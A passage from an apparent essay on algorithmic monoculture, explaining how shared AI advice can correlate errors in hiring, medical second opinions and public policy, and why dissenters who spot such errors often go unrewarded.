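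Contrarians are therefore most likely to correct an error quickly when they can check the true value easily, use their own money and don't have to wait long. They are least likely to do so when a convincing false story keeps spreading.

### Decisions in which nobody pays the dissenter

In many other settings, a person who spots the shared error has no way to bet against it. An employer who hires an underrated candidate gets a good worker, but can't profit from the mistakes other employers keep making. In the two-firm example, most of the benefit from one firm's independent judgment went to its competitor.

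Shared advice can make second opinions in medicine much less useful. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain disease in 10% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are independent. Both will miss it in only 1% of those patients. If both follow an AI advisor that misses it in 8%, each doctor becomes more accurate, but a patient with the disease who sees both now has an 8% chance of having it missed twice. A doctor who works without the advisor could catch some of those cases, but the hospital may not reward this. Like the managers who copy one another to protect their reputations, doctors may also face more blame for being wrong alone than for making the same mistake as everyone else.

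Public policy offers even less feedback. A government usually adopts one policy for everyone, so an official who correctly preferred another has no results to prove it. If many governments follow the same AI advice, they also lose the chance to learn from one another's different choices.

Hedden and Raghavan note that a single algorithm's mistakes can be easier to detect and correct than those of many separate systems. An improvement to a widely used medical advisor could help patients in every hospital that uses it. But somebody has to find the mistake first, and where no market rewards that work, an organisation has to pay for it.
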